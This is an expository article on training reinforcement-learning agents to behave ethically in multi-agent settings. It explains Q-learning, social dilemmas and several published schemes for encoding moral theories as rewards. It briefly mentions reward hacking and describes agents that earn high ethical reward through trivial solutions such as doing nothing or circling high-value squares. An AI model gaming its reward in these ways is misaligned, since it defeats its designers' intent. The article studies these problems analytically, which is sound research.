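# Training reinforcement learning agents to behave ethically in shared environments

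## Background: reinforcement learning with several agents, and machine ethics

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that a designer chooses. Training doesn't encourage the agent to respect anything the designer leaves out of that rule. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed will learn to cut in front of pedestrians if that saves time. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically, have therefore tried to include ethical considerations in the reward. This is harder in a shared environment, where several agents act at once and each one's results depend on what the others do.

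### Learning from reward

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (where the robot stands, who is nearby), picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward indicates only how good the chosen action was. The agent is never told which action was correct, as Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, so it has to try the alternatives to find out whether they are better.

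What the agent tries to maximise is its expected *return*, the total of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps counts as 8.1.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described in a 1992 article, is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. (Textbooks call these entries "values", which has nothing to do with moral values.) After each step the agent corrects one entry:

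$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much each update changes the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between the return estimated from the latest step and the old estimate.

Suppose the delivery robot's entry for pushing through a crowd is 2. It pushes through, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best entry is 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate of the return is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. This is 3.5 above the current entry, so the entry rises by a tenth of that, to 2.35. If the designer subtracts 4 from the reward whenever the robot pushes someone, the reward becomes −3, the new estimate is 1.5, and the entry falls to 1.95. The algorithm is the same in both cases. The penalty affects the robot's conduct only by changing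 the reward, so a large enough gain in speed would outweigh it.

A table works only for small problems. Chaput and colleagues give the example of an agent that decides how much energy to consume and how much to buy, each between 0 and 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one. That makes 1,001 × 1,001 combinations, or about a million possible actions in every state. For problems of this size, researchers usually replace the table with a neural network that estimates the entries, or with two networks, one that proposes actions and one that estimates their return.

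### Markov games and the prisoner's dilemma

Michael Littman's 1994 paper *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* brought Markov games, the standard model for several learners, into reinforcement learning. A Markov game has a set of states, and each agent $i$ has its own set of actions and its own reward $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Both the rewards and the probability of the next state, $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, depend on the current state and every agent's action. With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process.

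"The best policy" now has no meaning until the other agents' policies are fixed. Game theorists use the *Nash equilibrium* instead: a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. If $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the policies of all the others, the condition is

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i.$$

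An equilibrium can be stable but bad for every agent in it. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns the agent $3p$ on average, and defecting earns $4p + (1-p) = 3p + 1$. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns the agent 1 more and lowers the partner's payoff by 3. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, but it gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. A situation like this, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does, is a *social dilemma*.

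Two selfish Q-learners usually end up defecting. If both start by choosing at random, $p$ is one half, and each finds that cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2.5. Each then defects more often, which lowers the other's rewards. At $p = 0.1$, cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 1.3. Both learners are worse off, but defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so their rewards never lead them back to cooperation.

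If the agents play repeatedly and can remember the last round, an agent can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect in every later round. Against such a partner, always cooperating earns a discounted return of $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good whenever $\gamma$ is at least one third, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and learners that start at random are more likely to reach it because their first partners' choices don't depend on earlier rounds, so the best response is to defect.

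### Why other agents make learning unstable

In a finite environment with fixed rules, the entries in a Q-learning table are guaranteed to converge to the correct returns, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Other learning agents break the fixed-rules condition because, from one agent's point of view, they are part of the environment, and their behavior changes as they learn. An entry that was once accurate may no longer be accurate after that behavior changes.

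In the prisoner's dilemma this does little harm to learning, since defection is always the better reply. It can matter more when the best action depends on what the other agent does, as when two robots meet at a narrow doorway. Suppose a robot that goes while the other waits gets a reward of 2, and the one that waits gets 1. If both wait they get nothing, and if both go they collide and get −4 each. When each robot waits nine times in ten, going is worth 1.4 on average and waiting 0.1, so both learn to go. Once both go nine times in ten, going is worth −3.4 and waiting 0.9, so both learn to wait again. The pair can keep switching in this way without settling, even though each robot responds sensibly to what it has seen.

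An agent that has learned to behave ethically among some agents may therefore stop doing so among others. For example, an agent that has learned to cooperate with cooperators earns 0 per round when it meets a defector, and if it keeps learning from its own payoffs, it will stop cooperating. Chaput and colleagues make a more general point. Even if someone built a fully ethical agent, it would have to work alongside others with different ethical preferences or none, and its designer could not guarantee what they would do.

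Many moral questions also make sense only when more than one agent is involved. Judging fairness, for example, requires comparing what several parties receive. One common measure, the Gini index, runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality, and computing it requires more than one agent's income. Pradeep Murukannaiah and co-authors wrote in 2020, "Ethics is inherently a multiagent concern." Yet a 2018 survey that Chaput and colleagues cite found that many machine ethics systems contained only one agent.

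### Machine ethics: stated principles and learned conduct

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited a 2011 collection of essays on machine ethics, described the field's aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, so that they act responsibly through their own decisions. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine. Some merely have ethical effects, and some are safe because their designers built them that way. An *explicit* ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them, while a full ethical agent has something near human moral ability. Most of the field hopes to build explicit agents. The Q-learning robot with its penalty for pushing is a doubtful example of one, because its table holds only expected returns and doesn't mark which part of them is ethical.

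The neighbouring field of AI alignment aims more broadly to make systems act in line with human intentions and values. Machine ethics has drawn more on moral philosophy and, for most of its history, on logic. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes machine ethics as dominated by logic-based methods.

Researchers usually sort the methods by where the ethics comes from. *Top-down* methods start from a stated principle, such as a legal rule or Kant's categorical imperative, and turn it into rules a machine can follow. These methods are attractive because people can read the rules and sometimes prove things about them. In one system that Chaput and colleagues describe, a planning module proposes sequences of actions and an ethical module checks them, and the system's designers can formally verify that its behaviour stays within the rules.

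Reasonable ethical rules can conflict in practice. Chaput and colleagues imagine a drone that can stop only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military site. A rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the country's defences are logically consistent, but the drone cannot obey both. A designer can rank the principles in advance, but people disagree about the ranking. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a conflict between two of a robot's laws makes it stop doing its job, which endangers its human colleagues. They add that experimenters have reported similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots. They also doubt that anyone can define a word like "harm" well enough to cover every situation a robot might meet.

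*Bottom-up* methods let the machine learn from examples or experience, with no principle stated in advance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a language model's answers become its reward. Such methods can learn preferences that people cannot put into words, and can keep learning as preferences change. However, they need a lot of data and offer no guarantees, and Tennant and colleagues warn of reward hacking, where the agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. The examples may also be poor, because human behaviour is not always ethical. Chaput and colleagues note that people drive too fast and act out of spite.

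*Hybrid* methods combine a stated principle with learning. Tennant and colleagues favour them, and place all the methods on a continuum, with most existing work near the two ends. One of their main examples is a reward based on a moral theory, where a person states what counts as good and the agent learns from experience how to achieve it. Hybrids can still inherit problems from both approaches. One from 2009 stored past cases with a verdict on each and looked up the nearest case before acting. Chaput and colleagues ask what it should do if consuming 500 watt-hours was judged acceptable in the stored case, but the agent would now consume 600. Someone has to decide how much the extra 100 matters morally, because the stored verdicts do not settle it.

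Researchers don't always apply the labels "bottom-up" and "hybrid" in the same way. GenEth is a program that derives explicit rules from ethicists' judgements of particular cases. Chaput and colleagues classify it as bottom-up, while Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, classify it as a hybrid. Describing what a person wrote down and what the machine had to learn is usually more informative than using these labels.

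### From 2016 onward

Machine ethics researchers took up reinforcement learning late. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman made an early case for it in *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, a paper for the 2016 AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society. They treated people's ethical preferences as a hidden part of the state. The agent's reward depends on those preferences, but the agent can only gather evidence about them. In one deliberately absurd example, the agent does not know whether people prefer cake or death, and its best policy is to ask before acting.

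In 2018 Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin supplemented the task reward with an ethical reward based on how far the agent's behaviour departed from that of ordinary people. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), addressed a problem that a single ethical reward hides, which is that training an agent on one moral theory assumes the theory is right, and people disagree about that. They designed agents that act under uncertainty between theories. Since 2024 researchers have tried similar methods on agents that use a large language model to choose their actions. Ghasemi and Crowley, in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), object both to rule-based methods and to reducing ethics to a single reward, and argue for building on virtue ethics, which focuses on character.

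Vishwanath and colleagues have made the most systematic count of this work. They searched seven databases for papers published before 4 January 2024 that combined "reinforcement learning" with a term such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" or "value alignment". The search returned 605 results, of which they kept 62 as relevant. A stricter filter for papers that dealt directly with both subjects left 48, which is why both figures are cited. They acknowledge that their review is unlikely to be exhaustive because the field is so scattered. The search would also have missed studies of cooperation among learning agents that never used the vocabulary of ethics.

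The breakdown below counts the papers listed in their tables. Some papers count under more than one heading.

| Question | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Which part of the learner do authors modify? | Reward 22; policy 8; value function (the return estimates) 3; objective function 2; other 4 |
| Whose ethics or which theory? | Values of human experts or users 13; deontology 12; consequentialism 11; virtue ethics 4; unspecified 5 |
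| Which environment? | Movement with conflicting goals or values 10; fair sharing of resources 7; forbidden or preferred states 6; detailed simulations 2; other 10 |

The reward's lead is clear, but the figures for ethical theory are less reliable because most authors never named a theory and the reviewers had to infer one. They classed a paper as deontological (based on duties and rules) if it encoded rules or norms, and as consequentialist (judging actions by their results) if it had no explicit rules. Some of the 11 consequentialist papers may therefore reflect no moral commitment beyond the fact that a reinforcement learner maximises something. Most authors also did not say who had decided what counted as right.

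In the row on environments, movement problems form the largest named group, but four of those ten papers come from one team and use one small game, in which agents must carry rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Two more use versions of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues judged that only the sharing problems had been widely adopted across the field. The sharing problems range from simple grids where agents forage, share or steal to a model of water distribution among communities. Vishwanath and colleagues also found it hard to see anything specifically ethical in several of the forbidden-state problems.

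Research teams rarely used the same environment, so they mostly compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, and seldom with a rival method. These comparisons show that an ethical reward changes behaviour, as we would expect from how Q-learning works, but they give no reason to prefer one way of writing the reward over another. Vishwanath and colleagues similarly regard it as established that extra objectives and constraints can produce much of the behaviour people want, and they urge researchers to concentrate on how these should represent ethics.

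## Writing an ethical view as a reward function

To train an agent on an ethical theory, a designer has to decide which facts the ethical reward depends on and how many points each is worth. A utilitarian reward, for example, needs everyone's payoffs, while a reward for keeping promises needs a record of what the agent promised. Games with two players and two moves make these decisions easy to see, because the whole reward fits in a small table. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote such rewards for five moral agents and let the agents learn against each other.

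### Five moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In these formulas, $R_M$ is the moral agent's payoff in the current round and $R_O$ is its opponent's.

- The utilitarian agent receives the sum of the payoffs, $R_M + R_O$.
- The deontological agent follows a norm of conditional cooperation. It receives $-\xi$ if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
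- The equality-seeking agent receives $1 - \dfrac{|R_M - R_O|}{R_M + R_O}$, a two-person version of the Gini index, turned round so that 1 means perfect equality.
- The kindness agent receives $\xi$ whenever it cooperates and 0 when it defects.
- The mixed agent receives $\beta$ times the equality reward plus $(1-\beta)$ times the kindness reward, which is rescaled so that cooperating earns 1.

Tennant and colleagues set $\xi = 5$, about the largest payoff in any of their games, and $\beta = 0.5$. They regard equality and kindness as virtues, so the last three agents represent virtue ethics. Each moral reward replaces the game payoff, leaving these agents no self-interest to weigh against their ethics.

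The table applies the formulas to the background section's prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's own game payoffs in the first row.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (game payoff) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological, if partner cooperated last round | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
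| Deontological, if partner defected last round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed ($\beta = 0.5$) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent earns 6 by cooperating with a cooperator, instead of 4 by defecting, and 4 by cooperating with a defector, instead of 2. Cooperating therefore always earns it 2 more, whereas defecting always earned 1 more under the selfish payoffs. The agent has this incentive to cooperate even when its partner defects and takes the entire 4.

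The equality reward is 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, although they are three times better off when they cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the agent's average reward is $p$ for cooperating and $1-p$ for defecting. The agent therefore does best by making whichever move its partner makes more often, which means defecting against a partner that usually defects.

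The mixed agent is sensitive to details of the game that seem to have little to do with ethics. With the payoffs above, it earns the same reward against a defector whether it cooperates or defects. Tennant and colleagues ran their experiments with a slightly different prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 2 for mutual defection and an exploited player gets 1. The utilitarian totals become 6, 5 and 4, so cooperating still always gives the higher total. But the equality reward for one-sided defection rises from 0 to 0.4, so the mixed agent now earns 0.7 by cooperating with a defector and 0.5 by defecting. Changing two payoffs by one point each replaces the tie with a clear incentive to accept exploitation.

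### What the paired agents learned

The experiments also covered two other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, who get 1 each. Both get 4 if they cooperate, but if only one does, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 5. In the stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate, but only 4 by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

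Each agent was a Q-learner that observed both players' previous moves. It began by moving at random, and its share of random moves fell steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds. The team ran each pairing 100 times and recorded the final moves. The percentages below are shares of those runs.

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents | Both cooperate, 100% | Both cooperate, 100% | Both cooperate, 100% |
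| One of those four with a selfish agent | Selfish agent exploits it, 100% | Selfish agent exploits it, 56–57% | Selfish agent exploits it, up to 43% |
| Two selfish agents | Both defect, 100% | Both cooperate, 21% | Both defect, 36% |
| Two equality-seeking agents | Both defect, 50% | Both defect, 40% | Both defect, 48% |

Four of the five moral rewards led to the same behaviour and to equally good results on the team's measures of total payoff, equality and the lower player's payoff. This is encouraging for anyone who wants cooperation, but researchers cannot tell from these pairings whether an agent has learned a utilitarian or a deontological policy. To do that, they need situations in which the theories imply different actions.

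In the stag hunt, the selfish agent lowered its own reward by exploiting cooperators, since defecting against a cooperator earns it 4 and cooperating earns it 5. It did learn to cooperate with a program that always cooperated. Partners that were also learning made random moves early on, and the selfish agent probably learned to protect itself by defecting and didn't unlearn the habit in time.

The equality-seeking agents achieved less equality than the other moral agents, as measured by the sum of their own reward over all rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues traced this to unfinished learning. When they extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality-seeking agent learned to cooperate in every run. Longer training should stop it from exploiting a cooperator, because unequal payoffs earn less than 1. But two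 equality-seeking agents have no incentive to abandon mutual defection, which already earns them the maximum reward.

The cooperative agents differed in one way when they played fixed opponents. A program that always defects exploited the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents every time, but the deontological agent defected against it in half the runs. The deontological agent's norm doesn't cover defectors, so both moves earn 0 and it chooses between them at random. Against a selfish learner, though, it cooperated in every run and lost. The reward doesn't favour cooperation there either, so the result probably depends on a detail of the learning program, such as how it breaks ties.

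With equal weights on equality and kindness, the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. The formula implies that, in the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, defecting becomes the better reply to a constant defector once the equality weight $\beta$ passes 0.625. In practice, the mixed agent began to protect itself only when $\beta$ exceeded 0.8, and it then behaved like a pure equality-seeker. Adjusting this weight would therefore not produce an agent that is kind but still protects itself.

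Rewards that favour the same policy can also differ in how easily an agent learns it. When agents chose only 5% of their moves at random from the start, pairs of utilitarian agents settled on each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of the runs, while the deontological and kindness agents still cooperated. This is probably because every entry in the Q-table starts at 0 and the utilitarian reward is positive for every outcome, so whichever move an agent tries first soon has a higher entry than the untried one. The reward for defecting is zero for kindness agents and zero or less for deontological agents.

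### Duties and praiseworthy acts

The deontological agent only loses points, for breaking a rule, and the kindness agent only gains them. This matches an old distinction in moral philosophy between what people must do and what it is good to do beyond that. Giving to charity, for example, may be praiseworthy without being a duty. A list of duties leaves out such acts, which philosophers call *supererogatory*.

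Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, put both parts into one ethical reward. For each moral value, such as civility, the designer supplies a set of norms that prohibit, permit or require certain actions, and a score $E(a)$ between −1 and 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is. The reward is

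$$R_{\text{ethical}}(s,a) = \underbrace{-\,(\text{number of norms broken})}_{\text{normative part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max\big(0,\,E(a)\big)}_{\text{evaluative part}}$$

In the reward function of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks and gains up to 1 for a praiseworthy act. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted earn 0, because the researchers did not want to restrict the agent further.

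Their example is a small game in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Hitting someone breaks a norm and costs 1, and using the bin earns 1. The task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every step before that. Three policies are worth comparing:

| Policy | Task return | Normative return | Evaluative return |
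|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless of others | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 |

With only the normative part, the last two policies would tie at 0 and the task reward would favour the faster one. Civility would then require only that the agent avoid hitting people. With only the evaluative part, hitting a pedestrian would earn 0, the same as throwing the garbage harmlessly aside. The agent would still have a reason to use the bin, but it would have no ethical reason to check for pedestrians before throwing when the bin was too far away.

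Adding the two parts works well when they don't conflict. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest possible ethical return breaks no norms and is as praiseworthy as possible, provided that at least one policy achieves both. Suppose no policy does, because a robot can perform two fully praiseworthy acts only by breaking one norm. Leaving discounting aside, the robot would gain 2 and lose 1, so the reward would favour breaking the norm, even if the designer meant it as an absolute limit.

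In *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, goodness and badness come in degrees, as rewards do, but an action is either forbidden or it isn't. A penalty makes an action bad to some degree. Whether the action is also wrong, by the standard of the reward, depends on whether the best policy avoids it, which depends on all the other rewards the agent could earn. A designer who wants to encode a prohibition therefore has to check that the best policy avoids the action, as well as checking the penalty.

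### Rewarding help for the worst-off

The utilitarian reward rises with the total payoff, however unequally the agents share it. The philosopher John Rawls argued for giving priority to those who have least. The corresponding decision rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option under which the worst-off member does best. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) turned this rule into a reward for agents they call RAWL·E.

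After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group, $v_{\min}$, with its level before the action, and adds the following term to its task reward:

$$F = \begin{cases} +\xi & \text{if } v_{\min} \text{ rose} \\ 0 & \text{if } v_{\min} \text{ stayed the same} \\ -\xi & \text{if } v_{\min} \text{ fell} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, $\xi$ was 0.4, and the agent received the penalty whenever it passed up an action that would have raised the minimum. The term depends only on the direction of the change, so rescuing a starving agent earns no more reward than a slight improvement does.

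Woodgate and colleagues tested the agents in a simulated harvest. Four agents move around a grid, gather berries, and eat them or throw them to one another. Their health falls at every step and rises when they eat. An agent's well-being is the time it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can harvest only from trees and short agents only from the ground. In the "allotment" version, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

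The baseline agents used the same kind of neural-network Q-learning without the maximin term. They too earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, so they were not purely selfish. The averages below come from 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps each.

| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
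| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Episode length in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent's well-being rose by about a third in the capabilities harvest and by half in the allotment harvest, and total well-being did not fall. The RAWL·E agents also threw berries more often as a shared habit. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents adopt it. Under one norm that emerged, healthy agents with some berries threw them when a neighbour was badly off. The other gains were weaker. The fewest berries eaten by any agent did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the difference in episode length was negligible by the usual statistical standard.

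Some of the improvement may have come from lower berry rewards. RAWL·E agents earned 0.8 for gathering or eating a berry, while baseline agents earned 1. Woodgate and colleagues lowered these rewards so that RAWL·E agents wouldn't receive more reward overall, but this also made throwing a berry relatively more attractive. They did not test agents with the lower rewards and no maximin term, or agents rewarded for raising total well-being. The results therefore support rewarding concern for others in this environment, but they don't show that Rawls's rule works better than a utilitarian one.

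The published settings also don't fit the results. Agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so none could starve within 50 steps. But some episodes ended early because every agent had died. At least one of the settings is probably misprinted.

### Choosing the numbers

Neither Rawls's theory nor the norm of conditional cooperation implies a particular number, such as a bonus of 0.4 or a penalty of 5, so designers usually find these numbers by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, point out that published rewards for self-driving cars penalise a collision by between 10 and 1,000 points. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write an effective reward for only a 4 × 4 grid.

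These magnitudes matter most when a designer combines several moral considerations. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that moral theories usually share no common scale, so the result of adding their rewards depends on the units. For example, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving cars, includes two optional ethical terms: a "utilitarian" penalty proportional to the number of people injured, and a "Kantian" penalty of 100 for deliberately driving through a pedestrian to reduce injuries elsewhere. The stated reason for choosing 100 is that it exceeds any positive reward the car could earn, so the car will never choose such an action. But the car can also gain by avoiding other penalties. If the penalty for each injury were 10, hitting one pedestrian to prevent twelve other injuries would add 110 points of penalties and avoid 120. The car would break the rule against using people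 as a means whenever doing so avoided more than 110 points of other penalties.

Rigley and colleagues propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use for decisions in their own fields. They tested the idea on simulated drones in three scenarios, each with five maps of 20 × 20 squares:

- A drone chooses a route for dropping aid after a disaster. The modelled reward multiplies three predictions for each square: lives lost, lives affected and the cost of the damage.
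- A drone crosses a game reserve. The modelled reward uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predator and prey numbers, and penalises the predicted difference between the ecosystem with the drone and without it.
- A drone carries a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. The modelled reward uses an estimate of the chance of survival after $t$ minutes, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$.

A model such as the survival formula can account for how the harm of an extra minute's delay depends on when it occurs. Survival falls from about 55% at one minute to 37% at two, but only from 14.3% at ten minutes to 13.5% at eleven. A fixed penalty per minute would be the same for both delays.

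For comparison, a programmer wrote five rewards by hand for each scenario, adjusting the numbers after each attempt. In the disaster scenario, the programmer tried 10, 50 and 100 points for reaching a badly affected square. Results from the hand-set rewards varied widely. The modelled reward beat their average for total damage relieved on four of the five disaster maps, although the best hand-set reward sometimes did better. In the game reserve, the modelled reward led to no disturbance on any map, while the hand-set ones led to significantly more. In the defibrillator scenario, it only matched the best hand-set reward, probably because the shortest route is best under either, and a penalty of 1 per step is enough for the agent to find it.

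These comparisons favour the modelled rewards because Rigley and colleagues scored the drones on much the same quantities that the models had supplied for training. A drone trained to maximise predicted survival ought to score well on predicted survival. The results show that one programmer's guesses were unreliable and that a good model can save a lot of tuning, but they aren't independent evidence that the drones trained with modelled rewards behaved more ethically.

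The models did not remove the need for hand-set choices either. In the disaster and defibrillator scenarios, Rigley and colleagues had to subtract the highest value on the map from every square's reward, because otherwise the drone might circle around high-value squares instead of finishing. This makes every reward zero or negative, so extra steps usually lower the total reward, which encourages shorter routes. The disaster score, however, adds up the damage relieved over the whole route, which may help explain why some hand-set rewards did better in that scenario.

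A model also doesn't determine which predictions matter morally. Multiplying the three disaster predictions means that doubling the expected cost of damage in a square raises the square's value, before the subtraction, as much as doubling the expected deaths. Rigley and colleagues state that they assumed the predictions were equally important. That is an ethical judgement, and someone who thinks lives matter more than property would reject it however accurate the predictions were.

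### Trivial solutions and simplified theories

An agent can sometimes earn a high ethical reward without doing anything the designer would call ethical. Mutual defection satisfies the equality reward in the prisoner's dilemma, and a drone circling a disaster area could have satisfied an unadjusted aid reward. If the reward consists only of penalties, an agent can avoid them all by doing nothing, unless some norm requires action. Designers can catch many of these problems before training by calculating the reward for a few crude policies, such as never acting or always repeating the same action. If one of these earns as much as the intended behaviour, the ethical reward gives the agent no incentive to learn anything better.

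A harder problem is that a reward may capture so little of a theory that the theory's name misleads. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents represent very simplified ethical systems. Their deontological agent follows a single norm, chosen because it promotes cooperation, and they note that an agent with a different norm, such as defecting against defectors, might behave quite differently. Their results therefore apply to conditional cooperation, not to duty-based ethics in general. RAWL·E simplifies differently, by applying maximin each time an agent throws a berry, whereas Rawls proposed his principles of justice for the basic institutions of a society.

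A reward function can imply an ethical view that no one holds. In Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's cake-or-death example, the agent earns 1 for baking a cake if baking cakes is ethical, and 3 for killing three people if killing is ethical. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* objects that the reward defines what is morally best in this model, so killing three people becomes the right thing to do if the answer is "death". The example may be a joke, but a serious mistake in a reward would cause the same problem, because the agent has no other standard by which to recognise the mistake.

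Some theories may also be hard to express as rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that reward-based methods suit only theories that can be restated in terms of consequences, and philosophers disagree about whether every theory can be. For example, Kant held that people must never be treated merely as a means, but the "Kantian" driving penalty only lowers the reward for such treatment, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

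## Learning the reward from people and from written rules

A designer can derive an agent's rewards from people or written rules instead of setting a reward for every good and bad act by hand. Researchers have tried recording how people behave, asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, and writing rules that a separate program converts into rewards. The agent still receives a numerical reward after each action.

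### Rewarding what ordinary people do

Someone building a supermarket robot would rather reward it for finding and paying for groceries than list every situation that might call for ethical behavior, such as meeting a lost child or finding a wet floor. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) proposed supplementing the task reward with records of how ordinary people behave, whether or not they were shopping. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever their goal, so behavior shared by people with many different goals should reflect their common ethics.

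Let $P_A$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_H$ the estimated probability that a person would. *Ethics shaping* adds this term to the task reward:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n\,D(s) & \text{if } P_H < \tau_n \text{ and } P_A > P_H \\ +c_p\,D(s) & \text{if } P_H > \tau_p \text{ and } P_A < P_H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because the threshold $\tau_n$ is close to 0 and $\tau_p$ is high, the agent receives a penalty for doing something people almost never do and a bonus for doing something they usually do but it does less often. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(s)$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities in state $s$ are from people's. The designer sets the weights $c_n$ and $c_p$.

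The penalty shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose the agent has two options, and people take the bad one 2% of the time. If the agent takes it 60% of the time, $D$ is about 1.7, but at 10% it is only about 0.08. The penalty for the same act is then about a twentieth as large, so if the task reward for that act stays the same, the agent could keep doing it occasionally.

Wu and Lin tried the method in three small simulations. In one, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 for arriving and losing 1 per step. Sixteen babies lie in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more. It also comforted more than the simulated people in the data, who reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot learned to plan its route. In the driving simulations,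 the shaped agent hit fewer injured cats with no significant change in collisions, and rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic but earned slightly less task reward.

Wu and Lin generated the data from random walks that obeyed rules they had written, such as avoiding quiet babies 95% of the time, instead of collecting it from real people. Their rules for the first driving simulation put sparing cats ahead of avoiding collisions, which many drivers would dispute. The experiments show that an agent can learn ethical rules from behaviour that follows them, but they don't test the assumption that people's ordinary behaviour follows such rules.

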